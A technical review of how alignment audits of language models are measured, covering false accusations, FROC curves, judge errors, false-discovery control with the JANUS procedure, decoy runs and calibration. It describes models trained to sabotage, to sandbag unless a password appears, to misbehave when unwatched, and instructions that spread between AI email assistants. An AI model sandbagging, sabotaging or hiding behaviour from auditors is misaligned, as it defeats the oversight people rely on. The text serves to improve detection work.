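Other tools produce false leads. One adds a vector to the target's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often output false confessions of misalignment. Agents with this tool succeeded in 22.3% of audits, compared with 35.5% for agents with chat alone. Agents that read summaries from Petri, whose default scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage, questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. In half of those audits, the agent used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. In a blog post,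 Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools in isolation can misrepresent how useful they are.

On AuditBench, a false lead does harm only if it distracts the agent from the right answer. With a clean model, a false lead could become a false accusation, but the benchmark can't detect this. A tool could therefore raise the success rate just by making the agent suspect more things.

Kane and colleagues showed how misleading evidence can be without a control. They trained five small models to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer, and five matching controls to always behave well. They then tried ten ways of eliciting the bad behavior. Five supplied the opening words of the model's answer, and five asked it to play another character. The controls misbehaved about as often as the models trained to misbehave. Agents on AuditBench can use the first kind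 of method, called *prefilling*, and an agent that saw only the answers of a model trained to misbehave could easily mistake them for proof of that training.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described three auditing agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), about eight months before AuditBench was released. Each agent had a different task, so their success rates measure different things.

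The investigator agent played an auditing game in which three of four human teams had earlier discovered the target's hidden goal. Single runs of the agent succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because the agent fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Pooling more runs makes it more likely that at least one has the right answer, but that answer must then be selected. If runs were independent, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten 75% of the time. Pooling ten or more runs succeeded only 42% of the time, so either the pooling discarded correct answers or the runs made the same mistakes. The game had only one target, which was guilty, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agent, so the 42% may be too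 high for a new target.

The second agent builds tests for a behavior that a researcher has already named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. This experiment did include clean models, but the agent didn't have to work out what to look for, a step where agents on AuditBench often fail.

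The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a target and looks for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviors, although with so few behaviors the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. It did this by producing many potentially concerning transcripts for a person to review. The agent therefore operates at a lenient threshold, and the reviewer has to decide what counts as a finding.

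A later audit measured how much this reviewer contributes. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it from auditors. They also included two benign versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of over 97% of being a saboteur and each benign model less than 50%.

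The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them into one report and a set of average scores. For example, if 1% of a model's conversations get a score of 10 for misbehavior and the rest get a 3, the average is 3.07. The benign models also misbehaved erratically, which easily hides a difference of 0.07. Using the highest score instead of the average would preserve rare evidence, but a benign model's highest score also rises with the number of conversations.

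The choice of control also affects which models are flagged. Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs would have stood out against the ordinary production version of Sonnet 4.5. But the two benign models also scored significantly higher than the production version, so a threshold based on that version could have flagged all five.

### A game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that shows what can happen when innocent models look suspicious. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones did so and on which tests. People made the final judgments, but they used AI tools heavily to read and summarize transcripts.

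Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar did this on many tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. The red team gave two of the three innocent models harmless but odd habits. Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small public model, padded with extra layers that only made it look larger.

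To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and each innocent model no more than 50%. These were its answers:

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

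In phase one, the team spent 160 person-hours examining the models without being able to train them. It caught one sandbagger, accused all three innocent models and missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, which it recommended as the only model fit to deploy. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer brought back its hidden abilities, so the team caught it and also cleared Maple. But the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, and ended up catching one sandbagger, missing the other and accusing two innocent models.

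Treating the probabilities as scores gives an AUROC of 0.33 in phase one and 0.58 in phase two. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are far too few to estimate an auditor's ability, but no threshold would have made the phase-one answers good. The probabilities are also poor measures of confidence. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated them to win, which would explain why so many are just above 90% or just below 50%.

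The team was right that Oak sandbagged but partly wrong about which tests it sandbagged on. It correctly gave a 75% probability that Oak sandbagged on hacking challenges, but it also gave a 92% probability for a reasoning benchmark on which Oak had not sandbagged. Across all models and tests in phase one, the team made seven accusations with a probability of at least 75%, and only the one about Oak's hacking challenges was correct.

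The accusation against Yew is the most striking, because the team had the same small model without the extra layers and knew it was benign. The extra layers led the team to expect a more capable model, so ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate. An AI agent made a similar mistake with Baobab. It reported strong evidence of sandbagging, partly because Baobab scored 49.9%, and suggested that Baobab had chosen a score so close to half to avoid attention, even though the benign reference model had scored only 30%.

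An earlier trial game had gone much better. The team caught one of two sandbaggers, was moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three innocent models. Taylor and colleagues conclude that false accusations were much easier to avoid because the innocent models had no distracting habits. An operator who tests an auditor only on ordinary clean models will probably underestimate how often it accuses harmless but unusual ones.

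### Free-response ROC analysis

Radiologists have long had to score lists of suspicions. A scan may show several tumors or none, and the person reading it may mark any number of suspicious spots. An ordinary ROC curve treats each scan as one case, so it can't distinguish one false alarm from several on the same scan (*TRUE-Colon*, 2026). With this method, a reader can also get credit for marking a healthy spot on a scan that has a tumor elsewhere.

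*Free-response ROC* analysis, or FROC, counts individual marks instead. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, cite work on free-response detection by Miller in 1969 and credit the FROC curve to Bunch and colleagues in 1977. The reader gives each mark a confidence score. For any threshold on that score, the curve plots two quantities against each other:

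lesions found = lesions marked above the threshold / all lesions

false marks per image = false marks above the threshold / all images

In an audit, a lesion corresponds to a hidden behavior, an image to a target model, and a mark to a finding. Suppose an agent audits ten guilty models, each with one implanted behavior, and ten clean controls. For each model, it hands in ten suspicions ranked by confidence. On the guilty models, the right suspicion is first in three lists, second or third in two, lower in one, and missing from four. The first three rows of the table keep a fixed number of suspicions from each list. The last two keep only suspicions above a certain confidence, and their figures are invented.

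| Findings reported | Behaviors found | False findings per model | Share of findings that are true | Clean models accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 3 of 10 | 0.85 | 15% | 10 of 10 |
| Top 3 | 5 of 10 | 2.75 | 8% | 10 of 10 |
| All 10 | 6 of 10 | 9.70 | 3% | 10 of 10 |
| Confidence of 50% or more | 5 of 10 | 1.30 | 16% | 7 of 10 |
| Confidence of 80% or more | 4 of 10 | 0.25 | 44% | 2 of 10 |

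AuditBench's scoring would report only the 6 out of 10. Increasing the list from three suspicions per model to ten finds one more behavior and adds 139 false findings across the 20 models.

Even a list of one suspicion accuses a clean model of something, so only a confidence threshold lets the agent report nothing. In this example, applying the 80% threshold finds more behaviors than reporting only the top-ranked suspicion, and produces fewer than a third as many false findings. AuditBench's agents already record their confidence in each suspicion, but to draw this curve, researchers would also need to run the agents on clean models and have the judge score each prediction separately.

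FROC has a few known weaknesses. One is that the number of false marks per image has no upper limit, so the area under the curve has no fixed scale. The *alternative FROC* curve, or AFROC, which Chakraborty and Winter introduced in 1990, replaces it with the share of clean images that have at least one false mark, as in the table's last column. The area under this curve is the probability that a real lesion gets a higher score than the most suspicious false mark on a random clean image. (An unmarked lesion and an unmarked image count as a tie.)

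Another weakness is that statistical models of FROC data usually assume that marks are independent, which critics consider hard to justify. Sun and colleagues defend the assumption for software that reads scans, because how it rates one spot is unlikely to affect how it rates another. This defense doesn't work for an auditing agent, which forms a theory about the target and then looks for support. An agent that wrongly decides a model is power-seeking may report that the model hoards information, resists shutdown and flatters its users, and all three findings would come from the same mistake.

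Scans with many lesions also count for more than scans with one. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* corrects this by weighting lesions so that each patient's weights add up to one. AuditBench doesn't need this correction because each target has a single implanted behavior, but a real model could have several problems.

Researchers must also decide whether to count false marks on every image or only on clean ones. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of low-dose CT scans, follows the recommendation to use only normal cases in one of its analyses, but counts false marks on all cases in the other because it had too few normal ones. In audits, another reason to count only on clean models is that an unmatched finding about a fine-tuned model may describe a real side effect of the training, like the invented user replies in AuditBench.

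### Errors of the matching judge

FROC analysis needs a rule for deciding whether a mark matches a lesion, and radiologists use quite different rules. A common measure is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the mark and the lesion, divided by the sum of their areas. *Fully Automatic Deep Learning Framework for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Detection* requires a Dice coefficient of at least 0.1, while *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* requires at least 0.5. If a mark and a lesion each cover 20 square millimeters and share 6, the coefficient is 0.3, so the mark is a hit under the first rule but a false alarm under the second. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy* instead requires the center of the mark to lie inside the lesion.

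These rules are at least explicit, so anyone who applies them to the same scan will get the same result. The overlap between two sentences is harder to measure. AuditBench's judge must accept a prediction that "strongly implies the true quirk" and reject vague or general ones. If a model grows peppier over a conversation, it isn't obvious whether the prediction "uses too many exclamation marks" should count. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report checking the judge's decisions against human ones.

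The judge also has its own threshold. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), a language model judged automatically written reports on liver scans and accepted 61.8% of them, a lower rate than two radiologists had. The paper calls this a desirable conservative bias. But the lower rate doesn't show that the judge rejects the right reports, because it could be rejecting good ones and accepting some that a radiologist would reject.

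Longer lists give a judge more chances to make a mistake in the agent's favor. If it wrongly accepts 2% of wrong predictions, and its errors are independent, it will accept 18% of lists in which all ten predictions are wrong. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the judge accepts lists that contain the right answer, a, and lists that don't, f:

true success rate = (measured rate − f) / (a − f)

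With a at 95% and f at 18%, a measured success rate of 58% corresponds to a true rate of 52%, and a measured rate of 35.5% corresponds to a true rate of 23%. A lenient judge therefore inflates the scores of weak agents most, which makes the gap between good and bad tools look smaller. To estimate a and f, people would have to label a sample of lists by hand.

### Testing each suspicion separately

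An agent's stated confidence may be no more reliable than an activation oracle's, so an operator might prefer to test each suspicion directly. Kane and colleagues' method, *limited-parameter fine-tuning*, could help with this. It trains the target on blatant examples of the suspected behavior but updates only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden form learns to show it more readily than one that doesn't. The score compares the result with that of ordinary training:

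R = behavior after training a share p of the weights / behavior after training all of them

An R near 1 means that the restricted training worked almost as well as the full training. The researchers tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that other researchers had failed to elicit in an extensive search.

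The method gives each suspicion a number that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, and it includes a comparison with controls. But the best share of weights varies by model and behavior, and the difference disappears if the share is too large or too small. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires permission to fine-tune the target, and testing ten suspicions takes ten separate sets of training runs, plus a correction for multiple testing.

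## Reporting only the error patterns that beat chance: the JANUS audit

An auditor that tests many suspicions is likely to find at least one strong result by chance, and the strongest result is the one most likely to reach the report. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure that addresses this problem for a simple kind of finding. JANUS takes proposed explanations for a model's mistakes, such as "it fails on long documents", and selects which ones to report. A person or a language model can propose the explanations, but each must be stated as a yes-or-no property of the test questions. This restriction makes it possible to measure how often JANUS reports something false, which is much harder with free text.

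### Why the strongest pattern looks stronger than it is

Every measured difference is partly real and partly luck. Choosing the largest of many differences favors those inflated by luck, so the chosen difference usually looks larger than it really is.

Suppose a model gets half of 55 questions wrong, and an auditor tests 41 properties, each of which roughly half the questions have. For each property, the auditor compares the model's error rates on questions with and without it. If none of the properties affects the error rate, each difference has a standard error of about 13.5 percentage points. A difference of 30 points would be surprising for a property chosen in advance, but the largest of 41 independent differences would typically be about 32 points.

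Repantis and colleagues found a likely case of this in LongBench v2, a public test of how well models understand long texts. Of 34 candidate properties, a high density of entity phrases (roughly, names) stood out. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on texts with this property in one half of the questions, but only 5 points lower in the other half. The 36-point figure was therefore probably far off, though the drop doesn't prove that the true difference is zero.

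### The false discovery rate

Suppose an audit reports R findings, of which V are false. The *false discovery proportion* is V/R, or zero if the audit reports nothing. Nobody can observe it in a real audit, because V is unknown. The *false discovery rate*, or FDR, is its average over many repetitions of the audit:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the usual method of controlling it in 1995. It requires a *p-value* for each candidate, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real pattern. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

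p_(k) ≤ (k / m) × q

and reports the first k candidates. Here q is the highest acceptable FDR.

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives an exercise with five p-values and a q of 5%:

| Rank k | p-value | Cutoff (k/5 × 0.05) | Below or at the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | No |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.02 | No |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.05 | No |

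The largest k that meets the condition is 3, so the method reports the first three candidates, even though the first two miss their own cutoffs. Three fairly small p-values out of five are stronger evidence together than any one alone. The older Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding, would compare every p-value with 0.01 and report nothing.

The method keeps the FDR at or below q if the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. But the FDR is an average over all audits, including those with no findings. If an auditor examines only clean models and accuses 10% of them, its FDR is 10%, even though every accusation is false. So a 10% FDR doesn't mean that a given finding has a 90% chance of being true.

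### How JANUS works

Repantis and colleagues applied JANUS to Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes on three sets of questions. They built one of the sets, which has 160 questions. In each, the model must find a renewal code in a packet of linked tables. Half of the questions require a single lookup, from a project to its code. In the other half, the model has to go from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary, and then to the code.

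The auditor has to fix the rules for choosing and defining properties before looking at the errors. The researchers then split the questions into a *discovery set* for selecting properties and a *holdout set* for checking them. On the discovery set, they compute a *lift* for each property:

lift = error rate with the property − error rate without it

Over all 160 questions, the model was wrong on 65% of those that needed three lookups and 7.5% of those that needed one, a lift of 57.5 percentage points.

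JANUS creates *decoys* to find out how large a lift chance can produce. It picks a property at random, shuffles its yes and no labels among the discovery questions, and computes the lift again. The shuffled property covers as many questions as the original but has no connection to the errors.

Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys. For a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties whose lift is at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) the number of decoys. JANUS estimates the false discovery proportion as

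FDP(τ) = (L / K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

The share of decoys that pass is D(τ)/K. Multiplying it by L gives the number of real properties expected to pass by luck, and dividing that number by R(τ) gives the estimated share of selected properties that passed by luck. JANUS tries the size of each real lift as a threshold and uses the smallest one that keeps this estimated share at or below q, here 10%.

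In an invented example with 10 properties and 200 decoys, it would choose a threshold of 25 points:

| Threshold | Real properties that pass | Decoys that pass | Expected by luck | Estimated share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 1 | 3 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 35 points | 4 | 6 | 0.30 | 7.5% |
| 25 points | 6 | 10 | 0.50 | 8.3% |
| 15 points | 7 | 40 | 2.00 | 29% |

The strongest property would fail if JANUS judged it alone at 50 points. It gets through because the common threshold is 25.

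JANUS then computes the lift of each selected property on the holdout set. It confirms the property only if the same group still has the higher error rate, the difference is at least 10 points, and both groups contain enough questions. JANUS didn't use the holdout questions to select properties, so selection can't have inflated this second measurement. The 10-point minimum is a reporting rule, not a significance test.

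### Six patterns in one audit, none in two

On the table questions, JANUS confirmed six of the 10 properties. Five involve the three-lookup chain, either alone or combined with another difficulty, so they are probably versions of one pattern. In several errors, the model gave the name of the vendor or subsidiary instead of continuing to the code. The sixth had a negative lift. The model was wrong on 22.5% of questions when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables, and on 50% of the others.

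JANUS confirmed no error patterns on the two public benchmarks. The model missed 66 of 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and none of the seven properties passed even the discovery step. On LongBench v2, the model missed 59 of 115 questions, and none of the 41 properties passed that step.

SliceLine, a tool that searches for groups with high error rates, still found some on both benchmarks. One LongBench group, defined by three conditions, had an error rate of 93%. JANUS didn't test that combination, so its empty result doesn't show that the group is a fluke. But a tool that searches many combinations will find some extreme groups by chance, and the 93% isn't adjusted for this.

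The Benjamini–Hochberg method at 10% selected the same six properties on the table questions and none on the benchmarks, so the decoys had no advantage over a standard test.

### False reports and missed patterns

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, which removes any real pattern, and ran the whole procedure each time. They also measured *statistical power*, the probability of detecting a real effect, by simulating audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate from 40% to 45%, 50% or 55%.

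| Audit | Any false pattern confirmed, Benjamini–Hochberg | Any false pattern confirmed, JANUS | Real 5-point pattern confirmed by JANUS | Real 10-point pattern | Real 15-point pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table questions | 1.4% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

The holdout check screens out many false patterns. Without it, JANUS would have reported at least one false pattern in 9.9% to 23.0% of the shuffled audits, and Benjamini–Hochberg would have done so in 4.6% to 6.6%.

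The LongBench row is the most worrying. An audit of that size confirms a real 10-point pattern 1.5% of the time, but when no real pattern exists, it confirms at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time. The two figures come from different simulations, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the only real pattern were a 10-point one, a confirmed finding would more likely concern one of the other 40 properties than the real pattern.

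### What an empty report means

According to Hemerik, failing to reject the hypothesis of no effect means making no claim at all. An empty audit report is evidence against error patterns only to the extent that the audit would have found them if they existed.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that one of the MuSiQue properties has a real 15-point effect. JANUS would miss it 90.3% of the time. If false reports are about equally common with and without the real pattern, an empty report lowers the probability to

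0.903 / (0.903 + 1) = 47%

The auditor has learned almost nothing from the audit, though it would be more informative about large effects. JANUS detects a 37-point pattern in about 80% of simulated MuSiQue audits, so an empty report would lower the auditor's estimated probability of such a pattern from 50% to about 17%. In an audit the size of the LongBench one, an effect must reach 46 or 47 points for JANUS to detect it that often.

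More questions would help, but the holdout minimum sets a limit. If the true difference is exactly 10 points, the measured one falls below 10 about half the time, however many questions there are. If the true difference is smaller, adding questions eventually makes confirmation less likely. For larger differences, Repantis and colleagues give a formula for the approximate number of holdout questions needed:

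n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) / π + p₀(1 − p₀) / (1 − π)]

Here δ is the true difference, c is the minimum, p₁ and p₀ are the error rates with and without the property, π is the share of questions that have it, and z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. With a baseline error rate of 40% and equal groups, a 20-point difference needs about 70 holdout questions, a 15-point difference about 280 and a 12-point difference about 1,700. These numbers cover only the holdout check, and the pattern must also pass the discovery step.

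An empty report also covers only the properties on the list, since JANUS can't find a pattern that nobody proposed. The same limits apply when a generative auditor reports nothing about a model. If the auditor would have missed the behavior nine times out of ten, an empty report gives little reason to trust the model.

### Why too few decoys make the estimate optimistic

JANUS does not guarantee that its FDR stays below q, partly because its decoys are a limited sample of the lifts that chance can produce. Suppose none of 41 properties is real, there are 100 decoys, and all 141 lifts are independent draws from the same distribution. There is then a 41/141, or 29%, chance that a property has the largest lift. When it does, no decoy reaches that lift, so the estimated share of false findings is zero and JANUS selects a false pattern.

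With more decoys, this happens less often. The table compares the same calculation with what Repantis and colleagues measured on shuffled LongBench errors:

| Decoys | Calculated chance that the strongest false pattern passes alone | Measured: any false pattern selected | Measured: any false pattern confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 50% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 29% | 22.6% | 8.4% |
| 200 | 17% | 14.1% | 5.2% |
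| 500 | 15% | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 9.8% | 3.7% |

The measured rates are somewhat lower, probably because real properties overlap and many lifts are tied. Adding decoys can't reduce the selection rate to zero, because a q of 10% permits false selections in about 10% of audits with nothing to find.

Geneticists have made the same mistake with shuffled data. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, consider a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. If b of the m shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, it seems natural to use b/m as the p-value. But even if no gene matters, about 30 genes will beat all of their shuffles and get a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can remove. The remedy is to count the real result as one of the possible outcomes of shuffling:

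p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is then 1/1,001.

Decoy methods in other fields add one for a similar reason. Biologists who identify protein fragments, called peptides, compare each measurement with a database of real peptides and with a database of shuffled ones. In *target–decoy competition*, as Emery, Hasam and colleagues (2019) explain in *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection*, each real match competes against its own decoy and counts only if it scores higher. The number of decoy wins above a threshold estimates the number of false real wins, and the biologists choose the lowest threshold for which

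(1 + decoy wins) / real wins ≤ q

Barber and Candès (2015) proved in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* that this rule controls the FDR in the related problem of choosing which of many variables affect an outcome. Their decoys, called *knockoffs*, are artificial variables with the same correlations as the real ones.

Adding one to the number of decoy wins matters most when there are few findings. In another of Hemerik's exercises, six variables compete with their knockoffs at a q of 20%. Five real variables win, with margins from 0.5 to 1.2, and one knockoff wins by 0.8. Without the added one, the estimate at the lowest threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and the method selects all five. With it, the estimate is 2/5 and no higher threshold brings it down to 20%, so the method selects nothing. Even with no decoy wins, the rule needs at least 1/q real wins to select anything, which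 is ten at a q of 10%. Rajchert and Keich (2022), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition*, looked for a smaller constant. They found that at common limits such as 5% and 10%, any reduction either makes no difference to the findings or loses the guarantee in some cases.

JANUS pools its decoys instead of pairing each with a property, and it doesn't add one to the count of decoys that pass. If it did, at least five of the 41 properties would have to pass together with 100 decoys, while one could pass alone with 1,000. Adding one would still not give JANUS the guarantee that competition has, since Emery and colleagues warn that pooling decoys from different tests can cause problems with both power and FDR control.

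Competition has its own weakness, because it assumes that a false match is equally likely to come from the real database or the decoys. *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?* (2022) notes that little is known about whether this holds in practice, and that the way researchers make the decoys affects how strict the estimate is.

### What a decoy would be for free text

Repantis and colleagues tested only yes-or-no properties, so using decoys for free-text findings is an untested extension of their method. A sentence such as "the model flatters its users" has no labels to shuffle. A decoy would instead be another run of the same auditor, under conditions where the finding can't be true or can't be based on evidence from the target.

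Interpretability researchers have already proposed comparisons of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found some that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper describes how several methods for explaining neural networks also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends using such networks as a comparison, but calls this a low bar. The bar would be especially low for a generative auditor, which could easily tell that a network writing gibberish is not a normal target.

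More realistic decoys each test something different:

| Decoy run | What a high-scoring finding would show | How the decoy could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same auditor, clean model | The auditor accuses models that lack the behavior | The clean model may be less odd than the target and attract fewer false findings |
| Same auditor, activations removed | The finding doesn't depend on the activations | The auditor may behave differently when it has nothing to read |
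| Same auditor, activations swapped with those of another model or prompt | The finding doesn't depend on this target's activations | The other model or prompt may share the behavior or topic |

Removing activations shows which answers come from the question or from general knowledge, such as the oracles' reports of censorship. Li used a similar comparison to show that, on some tasks, tools that describe activations add nothing to what the target's input already reveals. But a finding can pass this check and still be false, so the operator still needs clean models.

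The estimate is right only if a false finding about a real target is as likely to get a high score as a finding from a decoy run. Suppose an operator audits 50 suspect models, pairs each with a clean one, and keeps only the highest-scoring finding from each pair. Above some threshold, the suspect model wins 20 pairs and the clean model wins one, so the estimated share of false findings is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. If unusual fine-tuning makes false findings about suspect models twice as likely to win as findings about clean ones, there would be about twice as many false findings as the clean models' wins suggest. The estimate can also be too high. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter invented behaviors especially often for the unmodified base model, so using that model as the decoy could make the threshold too strict.

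The auditor must also be unable to tell decoy runs from real ones, and a finding's score must mean the same thing in both. The clean models must have no accidental flaws. The operator should count runs or models instead of individual findings, because several findings may come from the same mistake.

An audit of one model usually produces too few findings for competition to report any at a q of 10%. The operator could instead compare the model's top finding with the top finding from each of 99 different clean models (not 99 runs on one). The p-value is then (b + 1)/100, where b is the number of clean models whose top finding scores at least as high as the audited model's.

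The holdout step is easier to carry over. After the auditor names a behavior, the operator can write new prompts, count how often the target and a clean model each show it, and require a minimum difference chosen in advance. This works only if the finding is specific enough to test and the prompts can trigger the behavior.

An operator can test whether the decoys work. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) describes *entrapment*, in which researchers add known false entries to a peptide database without marking them for the software, then count how many the software reports. An operator could likewise hide extra clean models among those to be audited. If there are as many hidden clean models as original ones, and the audit flags 18 originals and two hidden ones, then about two of the flagged originals are probably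 clean too. An estimated 4 of the 20 flags, or 20%, are therefore false. Counting only the two known mistakes would give 10%, which is a lower bound.

Such checks are easy to get wrong. Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published entrapment analyses and found that only three used a valid estimate. A common error was to treat the lower bound as proof that the software worked. They also tested three popular programs for one type of peptide data, and none consistently kept the FDR below its stated limit.

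## Thresholds that fail on new targets

Operators choose a threshold on cases whose answers they know, then use it on cases whose answers they don't. The false-alarm rate they measured belongs to the population Q that their clean controls came from:

false-alarm rate in Q = P(score ≥ τ | a clean case from Q)

Suppose the scores of the clean controls average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold τ of 1.64 flags 5% of them. If the clean models in the real audit are slightly more unusual and average 0.8, the same threshold flags 20% of them, and the control data can't reveal the increase. Calibration also depends on the population, because a stated confidence of 90% has only been checked against certain kinds of findings and may not hold for others.

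### Recalibrating on some secret words and testing on others

With labeled examples, an operator can rescale an activation oracle's confidence to match its accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues used their secret-word targets to test whether the match lasts. One of their methods, isotonic regression, replaces each confidence with the share of answers near that level that were right, without reversing the order of any two confidences.

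They split the data in two ways. A random split put half of the 6,000 samples in the fitting set and half in the test set, so both contained samples from every target. A split by word used ten secret words to fit the rescaling and the other ten to test it, so every test sample came from a target not used in fitting. Each cell gives the ECE on the test set before and after rescaling.

| Oracle | Log probability, same words | Log probability, unseen words | Agreement (T = 1), same words | Agreement (T = 1), unseen words |
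|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 → 0.021 | 0.172 → 0.127 | 0.067 → 0.029 | 0.061 → 0.094 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.046 → 0.021 | 0.072 → 0.100 | 0.178 → 0.021 | 0.225 → 0.099 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.152 → 0.024 | 0.184 → 0.038 | 0.136 → 0.024 | 0.123 → 0.038 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.138 → 0.019 | 0.142 → 0.017 | 0.152 → 0.022 | 0.145 → 0.019 |

On the random split, rescaling seems to work everywhere. On unseen words, it works well for the two larger oracles but badly for the two smaller ones. On Qwen3-8B, it made the agreement rate less accurate than it had been without rescaling.

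The worst of the five confidence methods, the number that the Qwen3-8B oracle writes, helps explain this. The oracle nearly always writes a confidence close to 100%, so the ECE of that number is roughly the share of wrong answers. On the ten test words the ECE was 0.691, so about 31% of the answers were right. Accuracy over all 20 words was 41%, so accuracy on the ten fitting words must have been about 52%. Rescaling therefore turned "100%" into about 52%, which was still about 21 points too high for the test words, in line with the measured ECE of 0.217. On the random split, both halves were equally hard, and rescaling lowered the ECE to 0.007 even though the written number is useless.

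For Qwen3.6-27B, the same calculation gives a gap of only about 3 points between the two halves, so its good result is partly due to closely matched halves. The halves for Qwen3-8B were unusually mismatched. Judging by how much its accuracy varies from word to word, the gap between two random sets of ten words has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Torrielli and colleagues tried only one split by word, and the average over many splits would probably look better for the Qwen3-8B oracle.

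A confidence measure that separates right from wrong answers well also stays better calibrated on unseen words, because its confidence falls when a word is hard. Forced choice had an ECE of only 0.043 on the unseen words of Qwen3-8B. A less flexible rescaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by a single fitted number, can help too. It leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't raise all confidences just because the fitting words were easy. This lowered the ECE of agreement on unseen words from 0.061 to 0.033, but it didn't help log probability.

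An operator who calibrates an auditor should therefore split the data by behavior, keeping every model, prompt and sample that involves one behavior on the same side of the split. This still can't test a threshold on behaviors unlike any in the collection. Holding out four of AuditBench's 14 behaviors shows how a threshold performs on behaviors that the same researchers might have chosen. Those may have little in common with the behaviors that an unknown developer's training produced by accident.

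### An alert threshold on new controls

Clean controls can also be too similar to each other. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI email assistants. It raises an alert when a reply overlaps heavily with stored emails, since a hidden instruction may have copied itself from one of them. Its errors are easy to count because it has a score and a cutoff, though it is not a generative auditor.

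Two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote 192 harmless replies, using 24 request templates with eight source records each. The requests called for acknowledgments, quotations, paraphrases or the reuse of a template. Xiao set the threshold for each model just above its fourth-highest score, which allows at most three alerts. Neither model had any. Each model then wrote 192 more harmless replies to the same four kinds of request, but with new templates and record formats.

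Xiao hid an instruction in a stored email and counted a reply as a working attack if the next two assistants in the chain obeyed the instruction it carried. Luna produced 19 working attacks in 72 attempts, and Sol produced none.

| Threshold | Luna: attacks detected | Luna: new controls flagged | Sol: new controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
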